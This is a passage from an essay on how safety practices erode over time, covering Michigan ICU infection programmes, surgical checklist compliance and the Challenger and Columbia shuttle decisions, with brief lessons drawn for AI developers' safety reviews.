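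In *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010) followed the project for three years. It began with 103 intensive care units in 67 hospitals. Each had to set up a team that included a senior executive, plus a doctor and a nurse who could each give it a fifth of their working time. Hospitals measured success in infections per 1,000 catheter days (one catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day).

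Before the project, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. Within three months of introducing the five practices, the median was zero, and it stayed there for the rest of the three years. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.3 by months 16 to 18 and to 1.1 by months 34 to 36. The starting mean is misleadingly high, because a single infection in a unit with only 20 catheter days produces a rate of 50. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for hospital size and teaching status, gives a better idea of the change. By its estimate, the infection rate was 62% below the baseline after 16 to 18 months and 66% below it after three years.

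The initial federal funding had ended halfway through. Over the next 18 months, the infection rate changed by an estimated −1% per quarter (confidence interval −9% to +7%). The gains had stopped growing but showed no clear sign of shrinking.

Thirteen units dropped out at the halfway point because they didn't want to pay a fee to the state hospital association. Their infection rates until then had been similar to the other units', so their leaving is unlikely to have made the results look better than they were. An analysis of the 43 units that reported continuously throughout the study gave almost the same result. A bigger weakness is that there were no comparison hospitals. The researchers didn't track the use of newer technologies such as antiseptic dressings, which may have caused some of the improvement.

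The low rates continued long afterwards. *Sustaining Reductions in Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections in Michigan Intensive Care Units* (Pronovost, Watson and colleagues, 2015) covered 121 units in 73 hospitals and found that the average infection rate fell from 2.5 in 2004 to 0.76 in 2013. That ten-year period is longer than any frontier safety policy has existed, and long enough for many of the original staff to have left.

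The units were never left to maintain the five practices on their own, so we can't conclude that they could have done so. When the funding ended, the project told each unit to keep its team, teach the practices to new staff during orientation, collect infection data every month and report the rates to the people responsible. Nearly all the units said informally that they were doing so. They also kept meeting the project's organisers to work on other safety problems, which the fee paid for. The insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan also paid hospitals a bonus, at first for submitting their data and later for keeping the statewide infection rate low.

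So the Michigan results show that a large improvement can last when an expensive launch is followed by cheaper support that continues indefinitely. They don't show what happens when support ends. By contrast, the hospital units that lost their badges stopped getting individual scores altogether, and nobody recorded whether anything replaced them.

A much smaller programme provides poor evidence that training wears off. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* reports that training cut infections from four in 2009 to none in 2011, but that the gains "were not sustained" over the following three years. The unit had one infection in each of those years, and its rate was still only about a fifth of the original. With such small numbers, a single infection determines whether the result is statistically significant.

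### Surgical checklists and what the record leaves out

The Michigan researchers counted infections, and had no money to check formally whether staff were still following each part of the programme. Many organisations instead record whether people completed the procedure. Surgical checklists illustrate the risk of relying on such records. Before the first cut, the surgical team is supposed to stop and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Someone then marks the checklist as complete. Steiny Wellsjo cites research in which checklists improved surgical outcomes, so teams have good reason to use them properly.

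A completed form is weak evidence that staff did what it records. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital whose own records showed 100% compliance. The observers found no operation in which the team carried out every item. A researcher who saw only the hospital's records would have reported that staff were still following the whole checklist.

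This is the thinning described in the first section. Ticking a box takes a second and the surgeon is waiting, so the conversation is easy to skip. If managers look only at the forms, team members who skip it get the same score as those who have it. An AI developer that only counts completed reviews would likewise be unable to tell careful reviews from cursory ones.

Sending observers helps, but people behave differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring of hand-washing and found that the auditors' influence didn't last long. A brief visit may therefore record better behaviour than is usual at the hospital. Dispenser counts avoid this problem once people have forgotten about the sensors, but they don't measure whether people rubbed the sanitiser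 in properly.

None of these measures is enough by itself. The infection rate comes closest to what hospitals care about, and staff can't easily improve it by following procedures just for show. But someone can still miscount infections, and a unit may go months without one even after its practices have worsened.

### What the lasting programmes kept in place

In interviews, the Michigan teams said their results held up because they had regular infection data that they trusted, and senior leaders who read the data and supplied what the teams needed. They also cited their firm belief that the infections were preventable, and the way hospitals across the state had worked towards a shared goal instead of competing. Pronovost and colleagues credited the ten-year results to continuing support and training in how to manage change. They advised policymakers to rely on such methods rather than on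 payments for performance, even though some of the Michigan hospitals had been receiving those payments.

The evidence from the drug industry is similar. Pharma Manufacturing, a trade publication, reports that the plants with the best compliance records in Anand's study had senior managers who treated the routines as non-negotiable, even under serious pressure over costs or deliveries. Those plants also ran their own internal checks. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Enno Siemsen, one of Anand's co-authors, recommends mock inspections with senior managers present, regular reviews of compliance figures and frequent checks on what workers are doing. A commentary in the same publication notes that compliance decayed less at firms with several factories than at firms with one, perhaps because a head office can send people to check on its factories.

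In each case, somebody regularly received information about how the practice was going and had the power to act on it. That also fits the surgical department, where hand-washing fell once managers stopped presenting the sensor data, even though the sensors kept collecting it. Orientation for new staff probably mattered too, since experienced nurses take their habits with them when they leave.

All of this is weaker evidence than the infection rates. The Michigan researchers say they didn't formally evaluate which parts of the programme sustained the results, and people whose project has succeeded tend to praise how they ran it. Nobody has taken a group of successful units and removed the executive or the monthly data from half of them.

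An AI developer could copy most of what Michigan did by giving its safety team protected time, training new testers properly and reporting the results to an executive every month. The infection data would be harder to reproduce, because a careless intensive care unit will probably have an infection within a few months, and everyone will know about it. If a safety review is careless, there may be no visible consequence for years, or ever, because the model happens not to be dangerous or nobody misuses it. The developer would have to create its own feedback, similar to Siemsen's mock inspections. For example, it could occasionally give its reviewers a model it already knows is over the threshold, without telling them, and see whether they stop it.

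## Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch decision

In the Michigan hospitals, staff could tell from a new infection that a precaution might have failed. NASA had similar feedback. After almost every space shuttle flight, engineers recovered the booster rockets, took them apart and measured any damage to the seals. They found damage more often than not, but NASA kept flying the shuttle. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

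The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by the former attorney general William Rogers, reported in June 1986. It concluded that NASA and its contractor had come to accept a growing danger, and that the decision to launch was flawed. Diane Vaughan spent the next decade studying the same records. In 1996 she published *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which argues that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that doing so led them to a bad decision.

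### The joint and its seals

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster's casing was a stack of steel sections. Workers connected the sections at the launch site, and the joints between them, called field joints, had to hold in burning gas. Two rubber O-rings, each slightly more than a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to close the gap between the sections, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary didn't seal. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint at the booster's nozzle.

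A test in 1977 exposed a flaw in this design. Thiokol's engineers filled a casing with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, although they had calculated that it would tighten. As the gap widened, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal, so it might not seal the joint if the primary ring failed.

Cold made this worse, because cold rubber springs back slowly and an O-ring has well under a second to do so when a booster ignites. In a 1985 bench test, Thiokol found that an O-ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

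NASA ranked the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed. In 1980 it put the field joint in category 1R, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that they couldn't rely on the secondary ring, and moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so on 28 March 1983 headquarters signed a waiver exempting the joint. Two NASA officials told investigators that headquarters signed it so the next shuttle could fly a week later. The official who signed it denied any connection with the flight. Many people at Marshall and Thiokol went on thinking of the secondary ring as a backup, and some of their documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

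### The flight readiness review

Before each launch, NASA held a review at four levels, starting with the people closest to the hardware. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres, including Marshall, checked those certificates at Level III and passed their conclusions to the manager of the shuttle programme, at Level II in Houston. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired the final review, at Level I. A management team oversaw the mission from 48 hours before launch and asked everyone to report any new problem.

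### From the first erosion to the launch constraint

When the shuttle first flew in April 1981, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, that November, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the Level I review for the next flight.

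According to the flight-by-flight table the Commission published, engineers found damage or signs of heat on booster seals after two of the first nine flights, though the boosters from one of the nine sank before anyone could inspect them. Starting in February 1984, engineers found such evidence after 12 of the next 15 flights.

NASA's safety check caused part of this increase. Before a launch, technicians blew air into the joint to see whether the rings leaked. They raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, because putty could hide a leak at lower pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through them onto the rings. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew the test could make erosion more likely, but they kept it because they wanted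 proof that the rings would seal.

The coldest launch before the *Challenger* accident was flight 51-C, on 24 January 1985, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and in one of them the heat reached the secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight. Thiokol said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

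In June 1985 engineers opened a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the secondary. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before every launch. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, five of which came back with more damage.

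Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the result could be "loss of human life". On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of the damage. They recommended speeding up the search for a fix and said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

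In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, drew up 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, which his own team was still trying to solve. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, but on 23 January 1986 staff at Marshall mistakenly marked the problem closed. The mistake may not have mattered much, because the Commission couldn't find the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any readiness review.

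### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. At 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call, which the Commission later reconstructed from testimony. Thiokol's engineers presented charts on past damage and on how cold rubber behaves. Their vice president, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

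Marshall's managers challenged him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when they asked him to.

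Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers settled on launching. When Thiokol announced its new position at about 11 p.m., Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its motor was ready, but that night he and his colleagues had felt obliged to prove that it would fail and couldn't do so.

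Soon afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument about the seals. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I review, knew of Thiokol's objections when *Challenger* lifted off. Its joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), and a field joint in the right booster failed.

A simple count of past flights would have supported Boisjoly's view better than anything presented that night. The managers had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, and those ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission later counted every flight and found damage to field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The higher test pressure doesn't explain the difference. Among the 15 flights whose field joints had the 200-pound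 leak test, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

### How Vaughan studied the decision

Vaughan was collecting cases of misconduct by organisations when she began studying Challenger. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), that NASA's managers had looked "amoral" and "calculating" in the Commission's account. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she changed her mind. She closely studied the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and, in the thirteenth month of the project, found that NASA's rules allowed what the managers had done in those cases.

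Vaughan started again, this time reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards in chronological order. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified in public. She used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineering risk assessments for all the shuttle's launches. She waited until 1992 to interview the five main NASA managers, because by then she knew enough to ask them questions that the Commission hadn't. The first interview with each lasted four to eight hours.

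Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography. An ethnographer normally lives among a group to learn how its members see things, and Vaughan tried to learn this from documents. The method's strength is that most of the documents were written before the accident, so hindsight couldn't influence them. The interviews lack this advantage because the managers had been defending themselves for six years by the time she met them.

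### How a warning became an accepted risk

Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeated the same five steps. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched.

Flight 41-B, for example, came back in February 1984 with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber from a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On 30 March, officials at the Level I review accepted that some erosion might occur. The next shuttle launched on 6 April and also came back with damage.

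The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is a margin of about 5%, which is small for a part with no reliable backup. But the bigger change was that people began comparing the damage with what the analysis predicted. In 1981 any erosion was a surprise, but after March 1984 the analysis predicted erosion of less than 0.090 inches, so each new case within that limit seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint.

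The pattern continued even after a result far outside the prediction. The nozzle ring from 51-B had lost nearly twice as much material as the supposed maximum. The engineers concluded that it had never been able to seal, and that a leak test at only 100 pounds had failed to reveal this. Since the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, they kept it, raised the test pressure on later nozzle joints and carried on. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failure hadn't made him doubt the similar analysis for the field joints. He replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger test. His answer was reasonable, as were most of the others.

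Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. She calls the first part of her explanation the "production of culture", meaning that people who worked together on the boosters built up a shared belief that erosion was an acceptable risk. *System Effects* explains that the way the evidence arrived made this belief easy to hold. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage had an unusual explanation, such as record cold in Florida, and so seemed unlikely to happen again. By 1985 damage was so common that people took it as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted.

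She also found that engineers and managers made these judgements together. The engineers who opposed launching *Challenger* had produced many of the analyses that justified earlier flights. Boisjoly testified that test results for the first moments of ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. But the agreement was less complete than the signed forms suggest. By the end of 1985, Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. He said so to other members of the task force but, as he told the Commission, "not to the right people".

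The five steps don't always lead to disaster. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the booster joint, and NASA used the same process to accept risks in other parts that never destroyed a shuttle. Vaughan's study explains how people came to accept one fatal flaw. Because she chose a case that ended in an accident, her study can't show how often accepting risks this way turns out to be a mistake.

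### Pressure that nobody had to mention

The belief that erosion was acceptable might not have lasted if NASA had been willing to stop flying while it investigated. Vaughan attributes its reluctance to a "culture of production". When the shuttle programme began, the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget, and the agency came to depend on flying often and cheaply to keep its funding. People at NASA and Thiokol worked within those limits every day and saw trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering.

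Vaughan's interviews show how cost and schedule pressure affected people's attention. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". Another manager remembered the staff being overwhelmed with paperwork as the launch rate rose. An engineer said nobody needed to tell him that the schedule mattered, because he could see people working evenings and weekends.

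Production pressure at NASA made it harder to get the time and money that might have shown how serious a doubtful problem was. This differs from the usual picture, in which a boss orders people to cut corners. Managers did delay launches. They had postponed *Challenger*'s three times and the previous shuttle's seven times, and the same booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months. NASA also stopped flying to repair a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it stopped for problems that people had already classed as serious, and after 1984 they no longer classed O-ring erosion that way.

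### Structural secrecy

The third part of Vaughan's explanation is about why the flight readiness review, which existed to catch a mistake like this, failed to do so. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of labour and hierarchy can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol concluded in a detailed analysis that low temperature had made it more likely that gas would get past the seals. Mulloy took an 18-page version to a review at Marshall. By the Level I review on 21 February, it had been cut to a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. The analysis had to be shortened because headquarters was reviewing an entire shuttle, but the people at the top had no other source of information about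 the joint.

Once the booster project had accepted O-ring erosion, the system for alerting others to it also stopped working. Projects had to report anomalies to Aldrich's office at Level II, which would have given him a separate record of the damage. When he looked through the files after the accident, he found no such reports on the erosion, because the project no longer classified it as an anomaly.

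Safety staff were no better placed to catch problems that NASA's engineers had underestimated. The agency's internal safety offices depended on it for their money and authority, had lost people as the number of flights grew, and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it visited only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already thought it was serious.

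Vaughan overstates how widely the O-ring problem was known when she writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about it and its history. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal" and said that nobody he knew had been aware of it. NASA's chief engineer told investigators that he would have demanded a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a backup. Headquarters received a full account in August 1985, which the Commission judged detailed enough to require action before the next flight. NASA's structure kept some senior people from learning of the problem, while others saw the details and accepted the advice to keep flying.

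Individuals also made choices on the night before the launch. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had made the decision not to take Thiokol's concerns to Level II. Mulloy considered the matter a settled Level III issue. Aldrich pointed out that, under the programme's requirements, managers had to report critical problems to higher levels.

### Following the rules

The Commission's members were angry that Mulloy had "waived" the launch constraint six times, because it sounded as if he had ignored it. But according to Vaughan, a waiver at NASA was a document that managers signed after an extra review, and it showed that they had followed the procedure for an exception. She found a similar misunderstanding over the phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, when he saw it on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the phrase on charts for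 other parts of the shuttle too. She also found a 1981 NASA document that told engineers to decide whether the dangers they couldn't remove were acceptable.

Vaughan's point about conformity holds for most of the history, but not all of it. NASA's problem-reporting rules required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall didn't. Her explanation of what a waiver meant shows that Mulloy was entitled to sign one, but not whether he could keep it within his own level.

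Normalization of deviance is therefore a different failure from skipping a review, or from the box-ticking at the children's hospital. NASA's engineers measured the O-rings, ran tests and argued about the results. An auditor who checked only that they had held each review would have found signatures at every level. *Challenger*'s readiness papers were several inches thick but contained nothing about the O-ring problem.

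However, normalization did lead to thinning, in the terms of the first section. Once managers believed that erosion was within their experience, they spent less time on it, and the Commission described the later reviews of the problem as "cursory". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's account to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and conclude that adding more rules is unlikely to be enough, since people can drift while obeying them.

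### What 24 safe flights could prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 earlier launches has an obvious attraction, but 24 is a small number. Suppose that each flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and that one flight's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then:

(1 − p)^24

If each shuttle flight had a 2% chance of a fatal accident, the chance of no fatal accident in the 24 flights before Challenger's last launch in January 1986 would still have been 0.98^24, or about 62%.

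To find the highest risk that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, or roughly one disaster in every eight or nine launches.

Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% at the engineers' figure and almost 100% at management's, so the 24 safe flights before Challenger favoured management's figure by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk was below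 1 in 100. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

The calculation overstates how much the earlier flights showed about the next one, because it assumes that the next flight will be like them. No shuttle had flown with its seals below 53°F, so the earlier flights revealed even less about a launch at 31°F. The calculation also treats each flight as either a success or a loss, and ignores the burnt rings, which were the most useful evidence NASA had. A flight counts as safe whether a ring lost half its thickness or stayed in perfect condition, but an engineer ought to be much more worried about the damaged ring.

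Vaughan stresses that tests and calculations persuaded NASA's engineers as much as the shuttle's safe returns did. But the tests covered only part of the problem. For example, Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a full-size ring had sealed, but they used a scaled test device rather than an actual joint.

### Did the managers know?

Many people have read the same events as knowing misconduct, in which managers understood the danger and launched anyway to protect the schedule and, in Thiokol's case, a contract. The Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its own engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as concluding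 that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. The words in brackets matter because someone who should have known of a danger may sincerely have believed there was none.

Vaughan answers that the Commission worked too fast and looked backwards from the accident. It had three months, relied on investigators' briefings and searched the documents by keyword. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, so its public hearings made the night look more like a contest between engineers and managers than it had been. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer in the room in Utah ever spoke in favour of launching, but the others' silence doesn't show that they opposed it.

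Some of her corrections are less convincing. She says the Commission misrepresented a 1977 report by Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, who had written that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, not that the design was. Yet the Commission quotes those words correctly in its chapter on the history of the joint. It also quotes a memo Ray drafted in 1979, which called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan is right that Ray later helped improve the joint and came to accept the risk, but his early objections were as strong as the Commission suggested.

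Vaughan also argues that Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" in July 1985 would have alarmed NASA's staff less than it alarmed the public, because the word was an official label for the effects of failure. Some readers may have taken it that way, but Boisjoly also used personal, unofficial language when he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch pad with it.

### The objections of Boisjoly, McDonald and Feynman

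Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. She reports that they corrected details and accepted her interpretation, except for Boisjoly, who told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch as hard as anyone and felt that her explanation left no room for individual choice. Vaughan records the objection without rebutting it. The others' approval is weaker support than it seems, because the managers who made the mistake had reason to welcome an account that attributed it to the organisation. Boisjoly had no such reason to accept her account, but his own testimony fits part of it. He said that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, and that he had felt there was nothing more he could do.

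Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, raised a different objection. While his colleagues in Utah conferred, he told Mulloy that he understood the motor to be qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, so a launch below 40°F would break NASA's limits regardless of the dispute over 53°F. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still about 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. He added that he wouldn't want to defend the decision before a board of inquiry.

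The managers broke a rule that night if McDonald was right about the limit, which would make "conformity" a poor description of their decision. If Mulloy was right, they obeyed a rule that did nothing to protect the seals. The testimony doesn't establish which man was right, and it also complicates McDonald's role. Hardy recalled that just before the break, McDonald had asked his colleagues to consider that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy had taken this as support for launching.

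Feynman objected to NASA's reasoning, which he compared to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one shot and concludes that the next is less dangerous. He also observed that the standards in flight readiness reviews tended to loosen gradually. Vaughan replies that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineers analysed the damage each time and believed the next flight was safe.

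Vaughan and Feynman disagree less than this suggests. Feynman allowed that managers might have "sincerely believed" their own figures, which he thought would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. That explanation is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* also quotes his view that NASA's officials had "fooled themselves". Vaughan has good evidence that they weren't reckless, but their good faith didn't make the inference they drew from each safe return any stronger.

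## Later tests of Vaughan's account

Vaughan drew her account from a single accident, so it needs testing against other evidence, some of which comes from NASA's later history. After losing *Challenger*, NASA changed how it managed the shuttle and then flew 87 missions over about fourteen years. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

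The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces what happened to NASA's reforms. It concludes that by 2003 the old problems were back: too little concern about unexpected results, safety staff who didn't intervene, and pressure to keep to the schedule.

### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA took 32 months to redesign the boosters and fly again. It appointed new directors at three of its centres and moved management of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, so that senior managers would hear bad news more easily. It also stopped describing the shuttle as "operational" in the way an airliner is, but continued to plan launches as if the shuttle were operational.

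In July 1986 NASA set up a safety office at headquarters. The presidential commission had wanted it to have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, but NASA gave it responsibility only for policy. Each centre kept its own safety staff, funded mostly by the projects they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. Independence therefore can't count as a practice that NASA lost, because NASA never fully adopted it.

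### Cuts and reorganisations

Other reforms did weaken. In early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA announced that it would cut the programme's budget by 3% to 5% a year. One reason was a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the commission and built up a bloated system of inspections. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power. The workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 30,100 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002, and the shuttle staff at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

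In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organisation. NASA's outside safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA largely took Kraft's advice. In 1996 it handed much of the shuttle work to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and later cut mandatory inspections by more than half.

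That year NASA also moved management of the programme back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed pre-*Challenger* structure, and resigned. He argued that NASA had gone ten years without a mishap under the post-*Challenger* structure and had no reason to give it up. Kraft's committee thought the shuttle had become reliable enough to need less supervision, a view that a run of safe flights could also support.

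NASA's safety arrangements didn't decline steadily, though. By 2000 its leaders had accepted that the job cuts had gone too far and started hiring again. In 2002 a new administrator, Sean O'Keefe, moved the programme back to headquarters. So when *Columbia* launched, NASA had restored one of the main reforms of 1986, at least on the organisation chart.

The Board found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself made the shuttle more dangerous, and saw "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. Its evidence about the safety staff is stronger. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and before each launch led a review that covered the official's own work. This is an example of thinning, as described in the first section. It would have been hard to spot from outside, because someone counting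 job titles would have found several layers of checking instead of one person.

### How falling foam became routine

NASA's original requirements didn't allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle, because the tiles protecting it from heat were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced technicians to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known this would happen. But foam kept coming off. Pictures are available for 79 flights, and they show foam loss on 65 of them.

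Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank attached to the shuttle. After the first known loss from this ramp, in 1983, NASA recorded an in-flight anomaly, which meant somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians repaired the tiles. The papers for the next flight contained nothing about stopping the foam from falling off again.

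In December 1988 debris from a booster's nose cap hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. NASA asked the crew to inspect the damage during the flight, using a camera on the robot arm. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said that without the plate the heat might have burned through. After the flight NASA switched to a better nose-cap material and considered the matter closed. The investigators had also noticed that attention to tile damage rose and fell with its severity, and they suggested keeping more detailed records, but NASA didn't do so.

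In 1990, flight reviews began to describe foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected repair time between flights. This was an easy step because NASA had always budgeted for replacing tiles. In March 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from an earlier flight. After another ramp loss that June, one NASA office classified the damage as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that it wasn't a safety issue. The first label meant that foam could endanger the crew, but people gradually stopped distinguishing between the two.

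One reform made after *Challenger* contributed to this. To direct attention to the most serious problems, NASA had begun sorting them into "out-of-family", for anything new or unexpected, and "in-family", for problems that engineers had seen before and believed they understood. NASA came to class foam loss as in-family, so it received less attention, even though it violated the shuttle's requirements. NASA was still sorting problems this way in 2003.

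In October 2002 a piece of the bipod ramp hit a booster and tore a hole in its insulation about four inches wide and three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Managers instead asked the tank team to find the cause by 5 December, although they planned to launch the next shuttle on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s flight. Because they hadn't classified the loss as an anomaly, no rule required them to resolve it before flying.

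At the readiness review for the next launch, the tank project's manager argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and, wrongly, that the ramp's design hadn't changed. The safety office at headquarters added an estimate that the ramp foam had a 99% chance of staying on. To get that figure, it had looked only at the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, and had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. When the Board had NASA go through all the available pictures, they showed losses from the left ramp on seven of 72 flights, or about 10%.

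The readiness papers for *Columbia* didn't mention the October strike. After foam hit *Columbia*, engineers asked for military pictures of it in orbit. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" and never got the pictures. As on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers had to prove there was a danger, and this time they needed the pictures to prove it.

### How much this supports Vaughan

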